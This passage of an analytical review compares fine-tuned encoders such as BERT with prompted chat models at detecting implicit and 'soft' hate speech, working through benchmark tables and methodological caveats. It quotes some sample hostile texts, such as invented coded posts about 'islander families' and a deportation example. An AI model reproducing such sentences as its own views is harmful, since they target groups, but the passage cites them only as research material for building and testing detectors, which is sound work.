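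Oddly, Llama did better with about 7% of the training data than with all of it. The SMARTER method may explain this, but the class sizes may also have contributed. The small training sample had equal numbers of each class and the test sample was fairly even, whereas most tweets in the full training data are harmless. A model trained on the full data may therefore have labeled too many test tweets as harmless.

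### An early result in Turkish

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Ability to Detect Hate Speech in Turkish Tweets*, Dehghan and Yanikoglu (2024) found a much wider gap with text-davinci-003, an older and now obsolete OpenAI model that they call "ChatGPT" in the title. They fine-tuned BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT, on 5,924 tweets about immigrants and refugees and tested it on another 1,480.

| | Hateful tweets flagged (of 361) | Harmless tweets flagged (of 1,119) | Accuracy |
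|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 208 | 110 | 82.22% |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 121 | 192 | 70.81% |
| text-davinci-003, seven examples | 209 | 354 | 65.81% |

A system that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 75.6%, higher than either prompt's. BERTurk and the few-shot prompt caught almost the same number of hateful tweets, and the difference in their accuracy came entirely from false alarms.

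Some of these false alarms may reflect the labels. One example in the few-shot prompt says that every asylum seeker should be deported and the country cleansed of them. It is labeled "no", meaning not hateful, although the dataset has a category for hate speech that calls for exclusion. If a chat model flagged similar tweets with the same label, they would count as false alarms. BERTurk had thousands of labels from which to learn what these annotators did not consider hateful.

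Newer chat models have probably narrowed the gap, but none of the hate speech comparisons above includes a model as recent as GPT-6. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a related task. Its three leading zero-shot systems scored 0 to 2.6 points below encoders fine-tuned on matching data, depending on how the paper weighted its datasets.

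### Better detection or familiar labels?

An encoder that outperforms a chat model on held-out text may be better at recognising hate, or it may have learned what one group of annotators calls hate on the subjects they labelled. Testing on held-out text can't distinguish these explanations, because the text comes from the same sources and annotators as the training text.

Testing the same encoder on other datasets is more informative. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained models on one dataset at a time and tested them on several. The table shows AUC for BERT and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on three datasets: HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), and posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. When a model was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on, the table gives two results, one for each of the other two datasets used for training.

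| Model | Training data | HateXplain | MHS | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | same dataset | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| BERT | another dataset | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 | same dataset | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 | another dataset | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 | none (zero-shot) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

With matching training data, BERT beat zero-shot Gemma on all three datasets, by 0.20 on HateXplain. When BERT was trained on data from other sources, it was level with Gemma or slightly ahead on HateXplain and behind on the other two. A poorly chosen threshold can't explain the drop in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold. These results are strong evidence that BERT's lead depended on training data that matched the test data.

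But training Gemma on any one of the three datasets also raised its scores on the other two well above its zero-shot results, so some of what it learned from the labels was general. BERT may have been too small, or its pretraining too limited, to generalize as well.

Edman and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without training examples from the tested dataset, HIPPO performed about as well as GPT-5-mini, both overall and on the five detection tasks. It still kept about half of the gain in detection score that fine-tuning had given Qwen3. On AMI18's test for misogyny, it kept nearly all of the gain. Qwen3 scored 59.8 before fine-tuning, 78.4 after training on the other datasets, and 81.0 after training on everything. But in other languages, HIPPO was generally worse than the original Qwen3 at classification.

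Results on one HatEval task show how much a dataset's own labeling rules can affect scores. Part of the task is to decide whether a hateful tweet has a target, and HatEval counts only individuals as targets, while HASOC19 also counts groups. Edman and colleagues put no guidelines in their prompts, so GPT-5-mini was not given HatEval's definition. It scored 35.0, while HIPPO scored 80.0. When HIPPO was trained without HatEval's examples, it scored 29.3, below the 33.3 that Qwen3 scored without fine-tuning.

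Datasets differ in slang and targets as well as in labelling habits. Stormfront users have their own slang and favourite targets, and an encoder that has learned them really is better at detecting hate on Stormfront. Learning the annotators' habits can also be useful, because a platform whose own moderators labelled the training data presumably wants a classifier that labels posts as they would. The habits become a problem when someone uses a held-out score to argue that encoders understand hate better.

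### Fresh labels and written guidelines

The clearest way to separate the two explanations would be to have new annotators relabel the held-out test texts from a written definition, without seeing the old labels. If the encoder's lead shrank, part of it must have come from learning the old annotators' habits.

None of these studies did this, but the errors that Cheremetiev and colleagues examined suggest that it could change the results. NV-Embed flagged some tweets that the Implicit Hate Corpus labels harmless but that the researchers considered obviously hateful. In one, the writer claims to have worked out who is behind the idea of white guilt that is "ravaging" Western societies. A model that had learned the annotators' habits perfectly would call this tweet harmless and be scored as correct.

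A second option is to collect new texts as well as new labels. *SarcasTraps* trained its encoders on existing Turkish datasets that cover the same target groups as its new test. On the 278 new entries without sarcasm, the best encoder, a BERTurk model, had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.82, while zero-shot GPT-4.1 had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.99. The encoder's F1 was 0.83, only slightly below its 0.87 on held-out text from its own dataset, but it no longer outperformed the chat model. GPT-4.1 is much newer than text-davinci-003, so the different result from the earlier Turkish study reflects progress in chat models as well as the change of test.

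Another way to test the same question would be to put the annotators' own guidelines in the chat model's prompt. If the chat model then matched the encoder's performance, it could already recognise the hate and had lacked only the annotators' rule. GPT-5.1's prompt in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* did not quite contain those guidelines.

Girón and colleagues tried something similar. They replaced the question of whether a text was hate speech with ten narrower ones, such as whether it blames a group for society's problems and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. Each question came with a short explanation and a few examples. They then combined the ten answers using a decision tree, which is a simple set of yes-or-no rules, and trained the tree only on datasets other than the one they were testing.

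| | HateXplain | MHS | Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, one question | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3, ten questions | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BERT, trained on the same dataset | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Asking Gemma ten questions instead of one closed most of its gap with BERT on HateXplain and put it ahead on Stormfront, without changing its weights or using any labels from the tested dataset. BERT kept a clear lead on MHS. Some of the improvement may come from the tree, which learned from other datasets' labels how to combine the answers. Even so, Gemma could clearly recognise more hate than the one-question results showed.

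### Training data and architecture

When an encoder and a decoder are fine-tuned on the same labels, a gap between them can't be explained by different training labels. In *From BERT to Qwen*, Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) compared zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned models on one English dataset of over 100,000 texts. They fine-tuned two encoders, DistilBERT and a RoBERTa model, and a small decoder, Qwen1.5, with 500 million parameters. Both encoders had F1 scores above 0.80, and Qwen1.5 scored slightly higher. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which was not fine-tuned, did poorly with a zero-shot prompt, but adding eight examples raised its F1 by 0.15 to 0.20.

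Qwen1.5's small lead is weak evidence that decoders do better, because Qwen1.5 was trained for three epochs and the encoders for only two. Mon Gomis and colleagues also seem to have duplicated texts from the smaller class before splitting the data. If so, the training set contained copies of some test texts, which would inflate the scores of all the fine-tuned models.

Girón and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters on HateXplain. With a zero-shot prompt, its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance. A Llama model of the same size reached 0.91 after fine-tuning on HateXplain. BERT fine-tuned on the same labels reached 0.87, and the best of the larger decoders reached 0.93. The gap between the prompted and fine-tuned Llama was 0.38, while replacing BERT with a decoder about nine times its size added less than 0.05.

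Decoders can also overfit to one dataset. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral scored 0.92 on that dataset but only 0.52 on HateCheck. Mistral had scored 0.88 on HateCheck with a zero-shot prompt, so fine-tuning removed nearly all of its ability to tell HateCheck's hateful cases from its harmless ones.

Edman and colleagues' averages also suggest that architecture matters less than data. When they fine-tuned Qwen3 on each dataset separately, it averaged 68.0, close to the published records' average of 68.5. Pooling the datasets added 2.3 points. They didn't train an encoder on the pooled data, so HIPPO's lead over the encoders may come from having more labels.

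Edman and colleagues argue that BERT-style specialists couldn't generalise to new tasks as HIPPO does. The argument is reasonable for tasks with new categories, since an encoder can't follow instructions. It is less convincing for yes-or-no detection, because an encoder can be trained on pooled datasets if all their labels are converted to "harmful" and "harmless". They mention an earlier project that did this with 13 datasets and mostly BERT-like models.

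Decoders' better results on unfamiliar datasets could come from their size and pretraining. E5, one of the embedding models Cheremetiev and colleagues tested, is an encoder with 560 million parameters. Its developers started from a multilingual version of RoBERTa and trained it further to tell related texts from unrelated ones. After fine-tuning on the Implicit Hate Corpus, E5 scored 71.3 on ToxiGen, level with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and well above the RoBERTa classifier's 64.5. An encoder with better pretraining can match a much larger decoder, at least on this test. Fine-tuning matched encoder-decoder pairs, such as the Ettin models, on the same hate speech labels would show more directly whether architecture matters.

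## What comparisons found on unfamiliar and indirect hostility

Chat models usually catch more indirect, unfamiliar hostility than encoders that haven't trained on similar texts, often by a wide margin. The size of that margin is uncertain because the main results of the largest test include only hateful texts, which its makers chose using other classifiers. On other unfamiliar material, some small encoders have matched or beaten much larger models.

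### How SoftHateBench works

Su and colleagues built their benchmark by working backwards from real hate speech. They pooled about 266,000 posts from six public datasets, then removed harmless posts, duplicates and posts that too few detectors had flagged. From each remaining post, DeepSeek-V3.1 extracted the target and the hostile conclusion, for example that a group should be expelled. It then wrote a premise that would lead a reader to that conclusion. Finally, it wrote a shared value and a factual-sounding claim that would lead to the premise. Only the value and the claim appear in the finished text.

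DeepSeek wrote several candidates at each step, and a search kept those with the highest scores:

score = log(effect / cost)

effect = p(follows) × (1 − p(contradicts))

Both probabilities come from a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The score is lower if the inference is weak or surprising, or if it merely repeats what came before, so a high score means a reader should reach the hostile conclusion easily. Annotators checked the best texts for each group, which left 4,745 texts about 28 groups.

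DeepSeek then wrote two subtler versions of each text. The second version replaces the group's name with an indirect reference, and the third is a social media post that hides the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. The argument about the school might become:

1. "A school should put its children's safety first. Islander families bring trouble wherever they settle."
2. "A school should put its children's safety first. Families off the ferry bring trouble wherever they settle."
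3. "I've nothing against anyone, but isn't it funny that the school never needed a fence before the ferry started running?"

The table shows the percentage of texts that each model flagged. The first column covers the original posts.

| Model | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoders** | | | | |
| IMSyPP classifier | 77.9 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 17.0 |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
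| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| **Safety models** | | | | |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
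| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| LlamaGuard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

The safety models are language models that their developers specialised for moderation. On version 1, the encoders averaged 16.8%, while the six chat models averaged 61%. Without HateBERT, which may have had an untrained final layer, the encoder average rises to 25%.

But models within each category also differ widely. The IMSyPP classifier flagged slightly more of the version 1 texts than DeepSeek did, while DeepSeek flagged more of the version 3 texts. The category averages are therefore little help in choosing between the two.

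Part of the variation comes from what each model classifies as hate. On version 1 texts about "elites", the IMSyPP classifier had the highest recall, at 43.3%, while GPT-5-mini flagged 20% and DeepSeek flagged none. There seem to be only 30 of these texts, and many definitions of hate speech don't include elites as a protected group.

### Harmless texts

The table reports only recall, so some of GPT-5-mini's lead may come from over-flagging. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Reddit posts that people had labelled for toxicity, and GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.50. Tonneau and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.1.

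An appendix to *SoftHateBench* gives some reassurance by testing three chat models on a mixture of hateful and harmless texts. Su and colleagues took 500 hostile conclusions and had DeepSeek write friendly opposites, for example that a group should be welcomed. They then generated the harmless texts from these opposites in the same way as the hateful ones. They report accuracy and macro-F1, but not false positive rates.

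The rates can be worked out with two assumptions: that half the texts were harmless, and that the hateful half were version 3 texts. With equal halves,

false positive rate = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Recall on version 3 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6% | 71.1 | 49.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3% | 56.0 | 24.6% | 0.0% |
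| GPT-OSS 20B | 55.1% | 44.1 | 10.7% | 0.5% |

The assumptions are probably right, because these recalls and false positive rates also reproduce all three macro-F1 scores almost exactly. If so, nearly all of the models' errors were misses, and GPT-5-mini's lead over the other two is mostly real.

These harmless texts were probably easy to recognise, though, because an argument for welcoming a group is very different from one for excluding it. A neutral crime report that names the group is much harder to recognise as harmless. The test didn't include an encoder either, so we don't know how the two kinds of model compare at the same false positive rate. The IMSyPP classifier might catch much more soft hate if its threshold were set to flag 5% of harmless texts.

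Su and colleagues note that GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, caught less soft hate than the much smaller Gemma 3, and suggest that general step-by-step reasoning isn't enough to detect it. But GPT-OSS almost never flagged harmless texts, and Gemma's false positive rate is unknown, so Gemma may have caught more because it flags texts more readily.

*From Triage to Impact* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech, has a better comparison because it tests reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same Qwen3 model. The reasoning version had higher recall.

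### Texts that people didn't find hateful

A perfect detector wouldn't score 100% on this benchmark, because some of its texts aren't clearly hateful. Su and colleagues had three trained annotators check 500 of the texts in all three versions. By majority vote, the annotators accepted 85% of version 1, 76% of version 2 and 64% of version 3 as valid soft hate. They could identify the target in nearly all the version 1 texts but in only 68% of the version 3 texts. The models' scores may therefore have fallen partly because the later versions were less clearly hateful, and the models were right not to flag some of them.

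The following estimates assume that the same shares apply to the whole benchmark. If GPT-5-mini flagged only texts that annotators would accept, it caught 83% of the accepted texts in version 1 and 78% in version 3, so it hardly got worse. If it flagged every text that annotators would reject, it caught 65% and 22%. The published results don't show where the true figures fall between these limits.

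On version 1, this uncertainty can't explain GPT-5-mini's lead over the encoders. The IMSyPP classifier caught at most 45% of the valid texts, even if every text it flagged was valid, while GPT-5-mini caught at least 65%. On version 3, the encoder's maximum is 27% and GPT-5-mini's minimum is 22%, so the encoder could have caught more. A real lead for GPT-5-mini is still much more likely, since it would be strange for it to flag the texts that people rejected at a higher rate than the valid ones.

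The texts at least resemble real posts. The annotators also saw 155 of them mixed with 155 real examples of soft hate from X, and correctly identified which were real only 57% of the time.

### How the selection affected the encoders

Two filters probably exaggerate the drop in scores from the original posts to version 1. One used a panel of detectors to select the original posts. About half of the tested models were on that panel, which raises their scores on those posts.

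The second filter worked in the other direction. During generation, Su and colleagues discarded candidate texts that two encoders, a RoBERTa model trained on tweets and a BERT model trained on HateXplain, together classified as hateful. Neither encoder was in the main test, which avoids the most direct unfairness. But encoders trained on similar data are likely to make similar mistakes, so a text that got past these two is more likely than usual to get past the others. Su and colleagues used no comparable filter for the chat models, although DeepSeek wrote all the texts. It may have produced texts that it would also classify as acceptable, which could explain why it flagged so few of them.

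The encoders also had no training on soft hate, while the chat models received a prompt describing it. Even loosely related labels might help an encoder here, as they helped the chat model that Edman and colleagues trained. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune an encoder on some of the 28 groups and test it on the rest, with harmless texts included.

### Supplying the missing premise

Su and colleagues also investigated why models miss soft hate by giving three small chat models the text together with the premise a reader is supposed to infer. Qwen3's recall on version 3 rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. Adding the general rule that leads from the premise to the conclusion raised it to 94.2%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing steps.

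The conclusion may be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. For the text about the school, the premise would be something like "Islander families endanger our children", which is openly hostile. Qwen3 may have flagged the text because of that sentence alone. A model that could detect only open hostility would show the same improvement.

Showing the model the premise alone would be a useful control. If it flags 92% of the premises without the texts, the texts contributed nothing. Another useful control would be to add only neutral background, such as the line about islanders coming over on the ferry.

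### GPT-4 on three kinds of implicit abuse

Jaremko, Gromann and Wiegand (2025), in *Revisiting Implicitly Abusive Language Detection*, used three datasets with harmless sentences that closely resemble the abusive ones, which should make word cues much less useful. The first has 2,221 sentences from Twitter about gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in the other two, mostly addressed to "you", so these datasets test personal insults more than hate speech. One has 1,797 sentences, including euphemisms such as "You are truly the best at doing nothing". The other has 1,000 comparisons, such as "You are as smart as a Neanderthal".

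Jaremko and colleagues asked each chat model whether a sentence was offensive, yes or no. The table shows macro-F1.

| | Remarks about groups | Euphemisms | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 64.9 | 59.8 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 81.3 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
| Best earlier classifier | 77.7 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| One human annotator | 81.8 | 78.3 | 77.6 |

GPT-4, given no training examples, beat the best earlier classifier on each of the three datasets, but only one of those classifiers was an encoder. That was the classifier for the dataset of comparisons, a BERT model fine-tuned on the dataset and given extra features that people had labelled by hand, such as whether a comparison was dehumanising. The other two were simple statistical models that used only hand-labelled features.

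In this one case, a prompted chat model beat an encoder with matching training data and considerable human help. The lead was three points on 1,000 sentences, which could be chance, and the encoder had few training sentences.

The lead also depends on the prompt's wording. Jaremko and colleagues tried five words and chose "offensive" because it did best on average over the same test data. When they asked whether the comparisons were "hateful", GPT-4 scored 69.1, below BERT. But on remarks about groups, "hateful" scored highest of the five words, at 84.6. This makes sense, because a personal insult can be offensive without being hate speech.

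They also asked GPT-4 three narrower questions about the remarks on groups: whether a sentence describes a general habit or a single event, whether it presents the group as wrongdoers, and whether it presents the group as rejecting society's norms. A fixed rule flagged sentences that described a habit and met at least one of the other two conditions. With ten examples in each prompt, the rule scored 86.2 using GPT-4's answers. It scored only 77.7 using human answers. However, GPT-4 scored 86.3 when asked directly whether the sentence was hateful, again with ten examples, so the narrower questions brought no clear benefit.

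The best classifiers in the study combined GPT-4's answers to all of these questions. They scored 86.9 on remarks about groups and 79.5 on euphemisms, above the human baseline on both. That baseline measures how well one randomly chosen crowd worker's answers match the majority vote of five, so beating it doesn't mean that a model understands implicit abuse better than people do.

Jaremko and colleagues also tested the chat models on a fourth dataset, ISHate, which combines seven older collections and may be closer to real posts. The chat models did much worse on it than trained classifiers had in earlier work. The researchers left these results out of their main comparison because some labels looked wrong and because a trained classifier could learn to tell the seven sources apart by style. These are good reasons to distrust the trained classifiers' scores. But the result fits the usual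 pattern of encoders doing well on data that matches their training, and readers who see only the three main datasets will overestimate chat models.

### Results by type of implicit hate

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* introduces FAID, a system that sorts texts by what a reader needs in order to judge them and sends each type to a different detector. The paper tests it on two English datasets (the Social Bias Inference Corpus and Latent Hatred) and two Chinese ones (State ToxiCN and ProsCons).

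The overall comparison includes AmpleHate, a method based on BERT that models the relation between a target and its context. It trained on 800 labelled texts from each dataset, or 400 for ProsCons. GPT-4 got a prompt with a few examples. These are their accuracies:

| | SBIC | Latent Hatred | State ToxiCN | ProsCons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmpleHate | 74.7% | 66.7% | 73.6% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.4% | 64.5% | 71.9% | 82.9% |

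An encoder fine-tuned on a few hundred matching examples was therefore about as good as GPT-4 at detecting implicit hate on three of the four datasets, and better on the fourth. GPT-4 is old, and a current chat model might well do better.

The results by type compare a BERT model with an agent built on a chat model (GPT-4 for English and DeepSeek-V3 for Chinese). The BERT model learned from a handful of examples to fill a blank in a sentence about each text, and the word it filled in determined the label. The agent used ten labelled examples to write and revise its own guide to judging texts with missing context.

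| Dataset | Model | Surface meaning is enough | Hidden target | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | BERT | 81.6% | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| | Agent | 88.8% | 81.6% | 80.9% |
| Latent Hatred | BERT | 63.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| | Agent | 71.0% | 72.5% | 68.1% |
| State ToxiCN | BERT | 79.5% | 69.9% | 60.7% |
| | Agent | 83.8% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| ProsCons | BERT | 89.8% | 87.7% | 85.6% |
| | Agent | 76.3% | 71.7% | 91.0% |

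On the English datasets, the agent's lead was largest for texts with a hidden target, at 12 to 15 points, compared with about 7 points where the surface meaning was enough. This would fit the explanation that small encoders mainly lack background knowledge, but the Chinese results don't show the same pattern. On State ToxiCN, the agent's lead was smallest for hidden targets, and on ProsCons, BERT was far ahead on two of the three types. The types are also approximate, because a classifier assigned them and got about 19% wrong on SBIC.

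A third method in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* tests the knowledge explanation more directly. A chat model explained each text without being asked to judge whether it was hateful, and BERT then classified the text and explanation together. For texts with a hidden target, BERT's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 84.5% on SBIC and from 60.4% to 81.2% on Latent Hatred. This method beat the agent on both datasets. Accuracy rose by only 3 to 5 points on texts that needed missing context, and it fell on texts whose surface meaning was enough to classify them.

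This suggests that an encoder can often recognise a coded attack once it is given the background. But the explanations may have stated the hostility outright, as the premises in SoftHateBench did. The method also trained BERT further on the test texts, using its own predictions as labels, so the explanations may not account for the whole result.

The chat models are much slower. The BERT model took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per text, while the agent took from a few seconds to tens of seconds.

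### Encoders that kept up with larger models

Unfamiliar text isn't always a problem for encoders. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, GPT-5-mini and the encoder TweetHate had almost the same F1 on hate speech written by older language models, at 0.865 and 0.864. GPT-5-mini had a recall of 0.918, but its precision was 0.817, compared with 0.892 for TweetHate. Much of this text came from prompts designed to make a model produce open hate, which may explain why TweetHate performed so much better than the encoders in SoftHateBench.

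Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, tested encoders on a different task, deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. They fine-tuned two Ettin encoders on answers that seven automated judges had labelled by majority vote. Some judges were safety models and others were chat models with a detailed prompt. They then compared the encoders with the judges on 42,899 new conversations based on the JailbreakBench and AILuminate benchmarks.

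| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| Ettin, 150 million parameters | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Ettin, 400 million parameters | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
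| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 |
| StrongReject judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 |

The smaller Ettin model beat four of the seven judges that had supplied its training labels, including the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 4. Chat models and larger models therefore do not always do better on unfamiliar material. The Ettin model was also faster, processing up to 245 conversations a second, compared with 1.3 for LlamaGuard 4 on the same machine.

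The ranking reflects the models' thresholds as well as their ability. The Claude judge caught 99% of the harmful cases but flagged a quarter of all conversations, which sharply reduced its precision. Jeon and colleagues had tuned the Ettin models' thresholds on other data. Two of the three judges that beat Ettin follow the official methods of the benchmarks used in the test, so their definitions of harm were close to the benchmarks' own.

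Jeon and colleagues say that the labels describe the prompts and that nobody labelled the answers, so a polite refusal of a harmful request could count as a harmful answer. But the precision and recall figures imply that only about 5% of the conversations were labelled harmful, which is hard to reconcile with labels based on the prompts, since the two benchmarks consist mostly of harmful requests. It is unclear what the models were scored against, so the results are weak evidence about how well encoders detect harmful answers, and weaker still about how well they detect implicit hate.

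### The newest models tested

The most recent chat models compared with encoders seem to be Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *PersonaHate* (November 2026). The project uses language models to write hate speech in the voices of thousands of invented characters, as training data for detectors. Four older chat models that helped label the data caught 94% to 98% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but 28% to 39% of the posts they flagged were not hateful.

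*From Triage to Impact*, from October 2026, tested Grok 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Persian, but compared them only with other chat models. Wang and Song tested even newer models in September, but on HateCheck, which has few cases of implicit hate. The newest chat model with a published comparison against an encoder on implicit hate in English appears to be GPT-5-mini, from 2025. Current models may be much better at recognising soft hate, but no published comparison with encoders seems to have tested this.
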